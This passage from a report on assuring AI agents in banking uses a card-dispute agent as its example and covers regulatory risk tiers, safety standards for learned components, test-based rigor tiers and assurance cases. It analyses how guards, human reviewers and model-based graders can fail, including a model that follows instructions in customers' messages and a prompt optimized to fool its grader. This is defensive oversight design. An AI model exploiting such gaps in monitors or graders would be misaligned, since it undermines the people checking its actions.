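There is less evidence that guards share an agent's errors. Bensalem and colleagues argue that they do but did not measure it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents built on one model tended to fail together, which supports the claim in the simplest case, where the guard and agent use the same model. Until the bank has tested its own agent and guard together, it should credit a model-based guard only with reducing the number of problems that reach the code or a clerk. The bank would still need this test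 if it added a clerk, because people seldom refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

### When blocking does harm

A reactor has a safe state because shutting it down removes most of the danger, but the bank often has no equivalent. If the guard wrongly blocks a card freeze, a thief keeps spending. If it blocks a genuine change of phone number, fraud alerts keep going to a phone the customer has lost.

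Guards on cars have the same problem. Automatic emergency braking is simple enough to assure, but Bloomfield and Rushby call such interventions crude and note that forward collisions are only one of many hazards. They see a difficult choice between simple guards that brake too abruptly or too often and more complex ones that nobody can assure.

If the guard wrongly blocks 1 percent of the bank's 9,900 harmless daily cases, it stops 99 honest customers a day, about as many as the dangerous proposals it catches. Clerks then have to work out which blocked cases are harmless. Managers may respond by loosening the guard until customers stop complaining, which would invalidate the tests that justified its level.

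Safety figures alone would not show the harm done by wrong blocks. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer could block every action and still earn its certificate. The bank therefore needs a second requirement that specifies which actions the guard must let through, and it should grade the harm of a wrong block as it would any other failure. For card freezes, it might reasonably let the freeze go ahead and have a clerk review it within minutes, because a mistaken freeze is easier to undo than a theft.

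A guard that checks proposed actions also does nothing when the agent fails to propose a necessary one. If a customer reports a stolen card and the agent only sends a sympathetic reply, the guard has no freeze to approve or block. Ordinary software could start a timer when the customer presses a "stolen card" button and alert a clerk if nobody has frozen the card after five minutes. But if the customer mentions the theft halfway through a message about a hotel bill, something has to interpret the message before the timer can start.

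## Model risk tiers in banks

The bank in the running example would already have staff who decide how closely to check software that could lose it money. Since 2011, American regulators have encouraged banks to scrutinize each statistical model according to the damage it could do. These models seldom put anyone in physical danger, and many make errors often enough for reviewers to count them. Bank practice therefore tests whether grading models by the consequences of failure can work alongside measuring their errors.

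### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default.

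SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts. Reviewers would first examine the default formula's conceptual soundness, meaning the theory, assumptions and data behind it. They might find that the developers had used only loans from years of low unemployment. Ongoing monitoring starts once the formula is in use, and could reveal that the bank had begun lending to younger borrowers than those in the original data. In outcomes analysis, reviewers compare the formula's estimates with the defaults that occurred.

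Suppose the formula gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default within a year. The bank expects 200 defaults and sees 300. If borrowers defaulted independently, the count would normally vary by about 14 either way, so chance could not explain the extra 100. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the reviewers have to judge whether the formula is wrong or the year was unusually bad.

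Banks had to subject models to "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Under SR 11-7, their ability to do this depended on their incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer has the wrong incentive if their bonus depends on launching the model, and too little influence if the head of lending can ignore them.

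SR 11-7 prescribed no tiers. It asked for rigor in proportion to a model's complexity and importance, and banks commonly turned that into three or four grades with a fixed list of work for each. A simple version might look like this:

| Tier | Example | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The formula that decides most of the bank's loans | A separate team examines the design and data and reproduces the results; a senior committee approves | Monthly monitoring, full review every year |
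| 2 | A forecast of losses from card fraud | A separate team reviews the developers' tests and repeats some of them | Quarterly monitoring, full review every two or three years |
| 3 | A forecast of calls to the help line | The developers test it, and a colleague checks their work | An entry in the bank's inventory, and a new assessment if the use changes |

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and several related documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on these documents. The replacement is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps effective challenge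 and the three parts of validation.

The definition of a model now covers only "complex" methods. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

How much scrutiny a model gets under SR 26-2 depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, and can be measured by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is how important the model's use is, which is a matter of judgment. A third factor, inherent risk, increases with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions it needs. For example, a bank might use a short formula to set interest rates on $20 billion of mortgages and a much more complicated one to forecast help-line calls. The mortgage formula has far greater materiality, although the call forecast has more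 inherent risk. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

The guidance is not binding, and bank examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. But the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide" its choice of appropriate governance and controls for tools and systems outside the scope. An article in American Banker objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents on their own.

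The footnote excludes the dispute system's agent from SR 26-2. The refund tool, which enforces the $200 limit, is outside the guidance because it is rule-based software. If the bank also uses a conventional statistical model to score how suspicious each request looks, the guidance probably covers that model. The bank could therefore comply fully with SR 26-2 by reviewing only the scoring model, which neither interacts with customers nor moves money.

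### The promised request for information

In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments before the agencies decide whether to write rules. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned. The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' computer systems. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, one question is how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments. The agencies had also asked about AI in 2021, before banks had agents like the one in the example.

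Unnamed sources cited by CNA said in June that regulators were using existing frameworks to assess AI, including model risk management, even though the April guidance had excluded the newest systems. By October, regulators were asking banks what limits they placed on agents, how they approved and audited the agents' actions, and how they could shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

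### British and Canadian rules

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority made tiers an explicit part of its model risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Under these principles, banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models must assign each model a tier based on materiality and complexity. Unlike the American definitions, the British definition includes models with qualitative output.

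Canada's bank regulator published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The regulator expects banks and insurers to give each model a risk rating, and the guideline's definition of a model includes AI methods that process input data to generate results, which appears to cover the dispute agent. If so, a Canadian bank would have to rate the agent under the same guideline as its loan formulas, while an American bank would have to find other guidance.

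### The OCC's tiers for agents

The OCC partly filled the American gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners on "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes it as the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. It mainly covers generative and agentic systems. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, and Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that departing from it does not by itself justify a formal finding against a bank.

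The OCC's framework includes four illustrative tiers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), they range from tools that expose no sensitive data and are fully under human control, to systems that act at least partly on their own and could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. Tier 1 is the most critical and Tier 4 the least, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

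Examiners consider an action's consequences and reversibility, the system's autonomy, permissions and supplier, the sensitivity of its data, and whether people can trace its outputs to a reason. Technical sophistication alone does not determine the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

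Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports two OCC examples that help place the dispute agent in a tier. Real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, and messages that an agent sends to customers unprompted are in Tier 2. The framework does not assign fixed controls to the tiers, so the last column below gives one reasonable set, drawn partly from controls the OCC mentions.

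| Version of the agent | Likely tier | Reason | What the bank might require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions about the published card rules | 4 | It sees no customer data, and people make every decision | An inventory entry and occasional checks |
| Drafts replies that a clerk edits and sends | 3 | It reads account records, but a clerk controls the result | Trials on past cases, and protection of customer data in prompts and logs |
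| Sends replies by itself | 2 | It could mislead customers about fees or refunds | Independent testing, limits on what it may promise, weekly review of a sample |
| Pays refunds, freezes cards and changes contact details by itself | 1 | It acts on accounts, and a thief could exploit it | All of the above, plus simulated attacks, narrow permissions, limits on the rate of actions, a shutdown switch and a plan to compensate customers |

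The full agent belongs in Tier 1 mainly because it handles contact details. If the bank listed refunds as a separate use, it could argue for putting them in Tier 2, since a $200 payment is small and usually reversible. But the same model and prompt handle both refunds and contact details, so the bank would still have to treat them as Tier 1.

The bank also could not move the agent to Tier 4 just by removing its power to act. That tier, the lowest, is for tools that do not expose sensitive data, and an agent that only summarized disputes would still read names, payments and addresses. In the earlier assessment based on ISO 26262, by contrast, a system with only minor failures needed only ordinary quality procedures.

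### Human review as a reason for a lower tier

The bank might claim a lower tier because a clerk approves each change of contact details. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* says that the reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action, and that just clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. Greenberg Traurig adds that a large volume of approvals can leave reviewers too little time to intervene.

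Crowell & Moring suggest that banks may have to support such claims with records of approvals and interventions. If thieves target the dispute agent 20 times a day and it forwards every attempt to the clerks, a month of records should contain about 600 rejections. If it contains 12, either the clerks are missing nearly all of the attempts or the bank has greatly overestimated how many there are. The bank would have to find out which before claiming credit for the review.

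### Comparison with integrity levels

Under both bank tiers and integrity levels, systems that could do more damage get more scrutiny, but the two differ in what counts as damage and how approvers are convinced.

| | Integrity levels | Tiers under SR 26-2 | OCC tiers for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the grade | A protective function, a safety goal, or an aircraft function and its parts | A model in a particular use | A use of an AI system |
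| What raises it | Severity of the harm, in some schemes with its likelihood | Exposure and purpose, with complexity adding to the overall risk | Consequence, irreversibility, autonomy, sensitive data and other factors |
| Whose loss counts | That of anyone the hazard could hurt | Mainly the bank's | The customer's and the bank's |
| Who challenges the work | Someone other than the author, for more items at higher levels | Experts with independence and enough standing to force changes | Independent reviewers, with more frequent or deeper review for some high-risk uses |
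| Main evidence | Records of development and checking | Design review and comparison with outcomes | Tests suited to changing behavior, monitoring and audit |

#### Customer harm and bank losses

SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. This definition suits a loan formula, because the bank itself loses money when borrowers default, but it can lead an assessor to rank the dispute agent's functions in the wrong order. If refunds total $100,000 a day, the refund function handles $36.5 million a year, while the function that changes phone numbers handles no money. An assessor who measured exposure in dollars would therefore concentrate on refunds, even though a wrong phone number can cost a customer her savings. Considering each function's purpose as well could correct the ranking, but only if the assessor thought about how a thief could exploit a changed phone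 number.

Card freezes are an even clearer case because a traveler who cannot pay for a hotel may suffer badly while the bank loses almost nothing. The OCC's tiers suit the agent better because they count the effect on customers directly. The factors that Greenberg Traurig lists do not include how often the dangerous situation arises, which makes the tiers closer to aviation's levels than to ISO 26262. An assessor therefore cannot lower the grade by counting 20 daily thefts as a tiny share of 10,000 cases.

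#### Complexity

Bank reviewers working under SR 26-2 would treat complexity as part of inherent risk, so they would examine an agent with 40 tools more closely than one with three, even if the worst outcome were the same for both. This is an advantage over IEC 61508, which, as Bishop's argument about size showed, does not adjust its requirements to the length of a program. However, SR 26-2 provides no formula for how much extra work complexity should require.

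#### Independence

Effective challenge requires more of a reviewer than independence does in DO-178C, which only separates checkers from authors. It also covers the whole use of the system. If the bank's policy mistakenly lets customers confirm a new phone number through the new phone, a checker who compares the prompt with the policy will find no error. A reviewer who must challenge the whole use should ask how the policy protects anyone, and needs enough influence to stop the launch until someone changes the policy.

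Effective challenge is also harder to verify. An assessor can tell from the records whether the author of a test also reviewed it, but cannot as easily tell whether the head of card services would have listened to an objection. SR 26-2 gives more weight to the quality of a review than to the reviewer's place in the organization, which avoids empty formality but gives an outsider less to check.

#### Approval before the evidence is complete

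If a bank urgently needs a model, SR 26-2 allows it to use the model before validation is finished, provided that it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and adds controls such as restrictions on use. Aircraft certification has no such exception for passenger flights. The exception makes sense for a loan formula because the bank can limit its losses by starting with, for example, 100 loans.

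The bank could introduce refunds in the same way, with a cap of $1,000 a day for the first month. A cap is less suitable for changes to contact details, because a single change could allow an account to be emptied. Limiting the agent to ten changes a day would reduce the number of victims but not the loss to each. Holding every change until the account holder confirms it through the old phone would be a better temporary control.

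#### Measured outcomes

Banks can rely on outcomes to check a loan formula because the formula can be useful even when it is wrong about individual borrowers. The bank charges enough interest to cover the defaults it expects and adjusts the formula when total defaults drift too far from what it expected. Integrity levels are used for functions where people cannot accept a steady rate of failure or wait to observe one.

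The dispute agent has functions of both kinds. The bank could manage refunds the way it manages loans, by requiring changes when the error rate passes a set threshold, but it could not manage contact details that way.

Frequent changes also make past outcomes less useful. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC considers validating a system once potentially insufficient when a new prompt or a supplier's update can change its behavior. A loan formula may stay the same for a year while the bank waits for defaults, but an agent may change several times before its first results are complete.

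#### Several systems with one weakness

Under SR 26-2, banks should consider risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may depend on the same data, methods or assumptions. This is one of the document's most useful ideas for agents. Suppose the bank rents one language model for its dispute agent, the guard that checks the agent, and an assistant that answers questions about loans. A supplier's update that makes the model more likely to follow instructions in customers' messages would weaken all three at once.

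Safety engineers consider shared causes of failure when they combine components to protect against one hazard. A bank also has to look across separate products, whose owners may not know that they use the same supplier. Greenberg Traurig notes that the supplier may be hidden inside another firm's product, leaving the bank with no contract or direct contact with that supplier. The OCC still holds the bank responsible for the results.

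### Evidence that tiers work

The agencies attribute the 2026 revision to supervisory experience and industry feedback, but SR 26-2 contains no figures on how models performed under different levels of scrutiny. Fifteen years of practice show that banks can run a tiered system, but that record alone does not establish that a Tier 1 review prevents more errors than a Tier 2 review.

Comparing the tiers' error rates would not show whether stricter review works, because banks put their most complicated and important models in the top tier. These models might fail more often than the others even if stricter review helped a great deal. Reviewers also examine them more closely and so find more of their errors.

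A large bank could run a fairer test. It could choose half of 300 Tier 2 models at random for a Tier 1 review. A year later, people who did not know which models had received that review could count the serious errors in all 300. If 30 of the 150 models without the Tier 1 review had serious errors, compared with 15 of the 150 with it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The same test would work for refund agents, but not for failures as rare as stolen accounts.

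## Rigor tiers for prompts, tools and tests, and whether they are equivalent

The OCC's tiers help examiners decide how closely to look at an agent, but they do not specify what its developers must do to the prompt, tools and tests. A SIL or software level sets such requirements for ordinary code. The committees behind those levels have worked for some years on the closely related problem of what to require of components that learn their behavior from data.

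### Safety standards and learned components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, lists artificial intelligence in its table of software architecture techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says the standard does not recommend the technique above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The post treats this as guidance on AI in general, but the entry's full name, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", suggests that it covers only the use of AI to correct faults while a system is running. Part 7 of the standard also describes AI as an efficient way to support supervision in some systems. The entry is therefore weak evidence that IEC 61508 keeps learned models out of safety functions, and the IEC has it under review.

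In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki checked more systematically, going through every software development requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262. They counted 83 methods for preventing faults, finding and repairing them, or stopping them from causing failures. These methods are harder to apply to learned models because developers often cannot write a complete specification, for example of what a pedestrian looks like, and many trained models are uninterpretable.

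In their weighted count, only 26 percent of the verification methods still applied to an uninterpretable model that has a specification. For an interpretable model without a specification, 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods still applied. The bank has both problems with its rule about customers who seem to be reading from a script, because it can neither specify suspicion exactly nor interpret the model. Any method that works with both problems must also work with only one of them, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods could apply to that rule.

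### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, sorts AI components by the methods available for building them and by their role. A component is in class I if developers can build and review it under existing safety standards, class II if they need additional methods and can identify them, and class III if no known set of methods is sufficient. One system can contain all three classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while the trained network is in class II or III.

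The component's role determines its usage level. The examples in the last column apply the definitions to the bank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI component | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | A model that decides whether to block a new phone number |
| B | Used only while developing the safety-related system | A model that scores test runs |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The dispute agent, if code holds every new number for confirmation |
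| D | Unable to affect the safety function, because developers have separated the two | A model that summarizes the news on a separate network |

Existing standards apply to class I at every usage level. For class II, developers add requirements suited to the usage level. For class III, the report found no adequate methods at levels A, B or C when it came out in January 2024. At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for any class.

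The bank's refund tool is in class I. Its language model is in class II if someone can identify methods that reduce the risk enough, and in class III otherwise, so a bank that wants approval has an incentive to claim that such methods exist. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a comment on the report, calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

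A guard changes the agent's usage level but does not settle this question. The hold on new phone numbers moves the agent from level A to level C, but not to level D, because the hold faces more demands when the agent proposes more wrong changes, and the report gives a changed demand rate as its example of level C. The report's grid allows learning in service only at level D. An agent that saves notes from one case and reads them in the next arguably learns in service, even though its weights stay the same.

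### The state of the drafts

The third edition of IEC 61508 would build these classes into the standard. In IEC's draft of Part 1, the standard applies directly to class I, and to class II in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a draft technical specification. It does not apply to class III software, although SILs can apply to the hardware that runs it. According to IEC, voting closed on 13 November 2026. In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

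TS 22440 comes from a joint group of AI and functional safety experts, according to BSI, the British standards body. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI that developers use to build safety functions. DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The new IEC 61508 may therefore come out before the document it relies on for class II is final.

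Other industries are also revising their rules:

- **Railways.** The European software standard EN 50716 makes no recommendation for or against AI at its lowest grade. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to explain that the relevant table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.
- **Cars.** ISO published PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. ISO's *Road Vehicles* shows that a further part, on general requirements, was a preliminary work item in March 2026.
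- **Aircraft.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers applications that assist a person or work with one as a team. SAE, which publishes ARP4754, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a development standard for learned components.

Published schemes that grade AI by risk differ in what changes from one grade to the next. In TR 5469, the usage level and class determine whether existing methods are enough. In EASA's concept paper, the objectives developers must meet depend on how much the application leaves to people and on the assurance level of its function. The OCC's tiers affect how closely examiners look. A bank that graded its agent under all three schemes would still have to decide who should review a prompt and how many tests to run.

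### A four-tier illustration

The following table is an illustration and does not come from any standard. Each function's tier depends on its level in the bank's hazard assessment, shown in brackets. Tier 4 is the strictest, as in IEC 61508 but unlike in the OCC's numbering. Each tier includes the requirements of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Tools | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (QM) | Label every version; search for contradictions after each edit | Grant only the permissions the task needs; review and test the code as usual | Rerun a fixed set of cases after every change, including some malicious messages |
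| 2 (A or B) | Keep the requirements in a separate document, and link them to sentences in the prompt in both directions | Enforce in code every limit that code can express; reach statement coverage | Pass 300 different cases per function, written from the requirements |
| 3 (C) | Have someone other than the author review the wording; delete each safety sentence in turn and compare the results | Reach decision coverage; have someone other than the author review the code; check combinations of tools | Pass 3,000 cases per function, written by people who did not write the prompt; test the grader on known failures |
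| 4 (D) | Let no safety requirement depend on the prompt alone | Reach MC/DC; have a second reviewer check every safety requirement in the code | Pass a second set of 3,000 cases from another team; then have the agent propose actions on live cases without carrying them out |

Each entry tries to serve the purpose of an older demand.

| Older demand | Fault it addresses | Entries in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
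| Labeled versions, and new checks after a change | Test results belong to a different version | Labels and reruns |
| Review of requirements for consistency | Two requirements conflict | Search for contradictions |
| Robustness tests | The system behaves dangerously on abnormal input | Malicious messages |
| Traceability | A requirement has nothing that meets it, or a feature has no requirement | Separate requirements with links to the prompt |
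| Separation of critical software from the rest | A fault in a weaker part defeats a critical function | Narrow permissions, limits in code, and the Tier 4 rule for prompts |
| Structural coverage | Some of the product is untested or unexplained | Coverage of the tools, and deletion of prompt sentences |
| Integration tests | Parts work separately but not together | Checks of tool combinations |
| Independence | An author repeats a misreading when checking the work | Separate reviewers and test writers |
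| Probabilistic testing | The system fails too often in expected use | The 300 and 3,000 cases, and live cases |
| Tool qualification | A faulty tool hides an error | Known failures for the grader |

By the 3/n bound, 300 clean cases support a failure limit of one in 100, and 3,000 support one in 1,000. Tier 4 does not require 30,000 because the bank would struggle to invent that many realistic thefts, and because the safety requirement at that tier falls on the code. Tier 1 includes malicious messages because Hennell and colleagues' objection to dropping techniques at lower levels applies here. A team that never sends a malicious message cannot find the faults that such messages trigger. The scheme counts tests per function and deletions per sentence, so the work grows with the size of the agent. This partly answers Bishop's objection about program size.

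### Contact details at Tier 4

The function that changes contact details has level D, so it belongs in Tier 4. The bank first writes a requirement, outside the prompt, that the system shall change the details only after the account holder has confirmed the request through the old contact details. Since this requirement cannot depend on the prompt, developers build it into the tool that updates the record.

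The tool makes the change only if a confirmation has arrived from the old phone, refers to this request, and is less than 24 hours old. The second condition stops a thief who persuades the customer to confirm something else, such as a refund. Four tests are enough for MC/DC, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which exactly one fails. A reviewer who did not write the code compares it with the requirement and checks whether any other tool can change the same record.

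The prompt contains instructions to start the confirmation and explain the delay to the customer. If the agent ignores them, the customer gets a confusing answer but keeps her money. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the original edition of TR 5469, gives IEC 61508's order of preference for reducing risk as safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A sentence in a prompt is closest to information for users because it works only if the reader follows it.

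Suppose 12 sentences in the prompt concern safety. Testers run 300 attempted thefts with the full prompt and 300 more with each sentence deleted in turn, which makes 3,900 runs. They score what the agent proposes, because the tool would block most thefts regardless of the prompt. The two sets of 3,000 cases bring the total to 9,900 runs. At a minute per run, 1,000 copies of the agent would finish in about ten minutes. A person who spent 30 seconds judging each run would need 82.5 hours, or more than two working weeks, after every edit.

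### Assurance of model-based graders

The bank will therefore want a grader, which is a program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. A short program is enough for some questions, such as whether the log shows a phone number changed without a confirmation. A model is more useful for judging whether a reply misled the customer about her right to a refund.

Aviation's tool qualification rules are a good guide to how far to trust such a grader. The table shows how they apply to level A software.

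| Use of the grader | Nearest case in aviation | Qualification at level A | Could a bank do this for a rented model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores test runs | A tool that may miss an error | TQL-5 | Yes, by testing the grader from outside |
| Scores test runs, and the bank drops other reviews because of the scores | A tool that may miss an error and also justifies less work elsewhere | TQL-4 | Probably not, because it needs evidence about the grader's own code |
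| Chooses or rewrites the prompt | A tool that may put an error into the product | TQL-1 | No |

For the first use, the bank states what the grader must detect, fixes its version, and tests it on known failures. If the grader flags all 300, the bank can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100 failures of that kind. If it flags only 270, it detects about 90 percent, and 3,000 trials with no flagged failures support a limit of about one failure in 900 instead of one in 1,000. The bank also needs known good runs, because a grader that flagged everything would pass the test on known failures.

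Rechecking a sample of the runs that the grader passed is a much weaker test. Suppose the grader passes all 3,000 runs and people recheck 300 of them without finding a mistake. This shows only that fewer than one run in 100 is a hidden failure, which they could have learned by judging 300 runs without a grader. To support a rate of one in 1,000 this way, they would have to recheck all 3,000. Running the grader on known failures is more informative because each one tests whether it can detect a failure, but the result carries over only if the agent's real failures resemble the known ones.

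A grader that chooses the prompt is riskier than one that only scores it. Suppose software generates 1,000 versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the grader overlooks undeserved refunds that the agent calls "goodwill", a prompt that encourages them may win. Scoring the winning prompt again with the same grader would not reveal the fault. The grader does not need the strictest qualification if the bank reviews the chosen prompt as thoroughly as a handwritten one and uses a different grader for the approval tests.

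Under TR 5469, a model-based grader is at usage level B, so the report offers no adequate methods for it if it is in class III. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508-3 adds an annex on offline support tools, but for now an external test is the best evidence the bank can get.

### Three senses of "equivalent"

A bank that completes all the work for Tier 4 could mean any of three things by calling its assurance equivalent to an older scheme's:

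1. It performed the same activities.
2. Its evidence justifies the same confidence in the same claim.
3. Its system does harm no more often.

The answer depends on three premises about the parts of an agent.

**Tools that are ordinary software can meet the demands of older schemes.** The refund tool and the hold on new phone numbers are both ordinary software, so developers can specify them, trace each requirement to code, and test every decision. The bank can therefore carry out the same activities as under an older scheme and have the same confidence in a claim such as "no number changes without confirmation", as long as no other tool can change the record. This does not apply to a tool that contains a model or can run any command, because its developers can no longer list what it may do.

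Passing all 3,000 cases in a test set supports a definite statistical upper limit on the failure rate, under conditions that testers can at least partly check. In one respect this is better than the older schemes, which assign levels to software without measuring how often it fails. But the limit is far looser than the failure rates specified for SILs, and it covers only cases like those in the test. If further cases also pass, the limit tightens by a predictable amount, so the effect of added rigor can be measured.

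**Prompts have no accepted technique whose rigor is known to reduce dangerous faults.** Prompt reviews do find faults, such as the 15 contradictions that Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed. Nobody has established the link between techniques and failure rates for ordinary code either, but a proof can eliminate a whole class of faults from code. No prompt review can do this, because the model may not follow even a perfectly worded sentence. A second reviewer may improve the wording without changing how often the agent follows it.

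The third premise could be wrong, and researchers could test it cheaply. Twenty teams could write prompts for the same refund policy, and ten teams chosen at random could have their prompts independently reviewed. If the reviewed prompts led to clearly fewer wrong refunds over 3,000 cases each, that would be evidence for including prompt review in the tiers. The result would still concern common errors, so applying it to rare thefts would be an extrapolation.

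In the first sense, a bank can come close to equivalence, though deleting sentences is only a rough counterpart to structural coverage. In the second sense, it can reach equivalence for requirements that code fully enforces, but not for those that depend on the model's judgment. This is why Tier 4 is strict about prompts and moves as many dangerous requirements as possible from the model to the code.

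The third sense is harder to apply because the older levels also lack measured rates of harm. A bank can make a more useful comparison with the process that the agent would replace. TR 5469 mentions this approach, called GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"), among its criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose clerks currently let one thief in 50 change a phone number. If the agent and its hold stop 150 simulated thieves in a row, the bank can claim with 95 percent confidence that they do better than the clerks, as long as it measured the clerks on similar attempts. Showing that the same function meets the rate for SIL 1 would take 250,000 attempts.

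### Arguments for and against tiers

The best argument for tiers is that they would make firms do basic work that many developers now skip. Even Tier 1 would require tests of the prompt, which Tafreshipour and colleagues seldom found. Tiers also let a bank concentrate its reviewers on the functions that could do the most damage. An insurer or regulator could compare two banks' answers to the same questions, which is difficult if each bank invents its own form of evidence.

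Two banks could both complete the Tier 4 work and still have agents that differ greatly in safety, for instance because one bank faces more inventive thieves. The most serious objection to tiers is that people will read the label as a failure rate. A supplier might advertise a "Tier 4 agent", as suppliers already advertise SIL 3 pumps, even though the tier applies to one function at one bank. A manager who sees the label may then remove the hold on phone numbers because it annoys customers, without realizing that most of the assurance came from the hold.

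This objection is strong enough that nobody should publish a tier by itself. The bank could instead record the function, the version, the work completed and the measured limit together. An entry might state that the contact-details function of version 31 has completed Tier 4, that code enforces the confirmation, and that the agent proposed no unconfirmed change in 6,000 simulated thefts using 12 known tricks. Readers would see the size of the test and its main limitation, which is that thieves may know tricks it did not include.

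### Assurance cases for AI

Other writers would start from an argument instead of a list of required work. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes this view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Developers build AI with methods that differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards, so the IET expects them to fill the gap with "alternative safety arguments". It groups the matters to consider under ten pillars, including data, security, human factors and maintenance.

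The most complete proposal is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is an assurance case about safety. BIG means that the argument should be balanced (weighing safety against values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (combining social and technical evidence) and grounded (in established safety practice). The table shows the argument's four parts applied to the bank.

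| Part of the argument | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Is it fair to make customers who have lost their old phones visit a branch? |
| The whole system | Do the hold, the limits and the clerks control the hazards that the agent creates? |
| Models trained for one purpose | Does the model that scores suspicious requests work for the bank's own customers? |
| General-purpose models | What do the supplier's evaluations show about the rented model, and does it matter here? |

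Habli and colleagues expect more detail when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain, so effort varies with risk, as it does under tiers. The main difference is that the bank has to explain why its evidence is enough. A reviewer could ask why 12 kinds of theft are sufficient, whereas someone checking compliance with Tier 4 would only confirm that the tests took place. The first part also covers a harm the tiers would miss, because a hold that works perfectly can still shut out customers who cannot travel to a branch.

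Safety cases have a long history but little direct evidence of success, so on this point assurance cases have no advantage over integrity levels. British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale fire, and other industries often did so after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that robust evidence of safety cases' effectiveness is lacking, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible.

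AI developers have also changed the method they borrowed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They found that developers mostly use these cases to argue, after a model is built, that it is safe to deploy because tests have not revealed a dangerous problem. Aerospace engineers instead rely on decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one part of their argument. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI developers adopt none of the techniques that safety-critical industries use, they lose their reason for citing those industries. Developers who copy only the numbering of a rigor tier lose that reason too.

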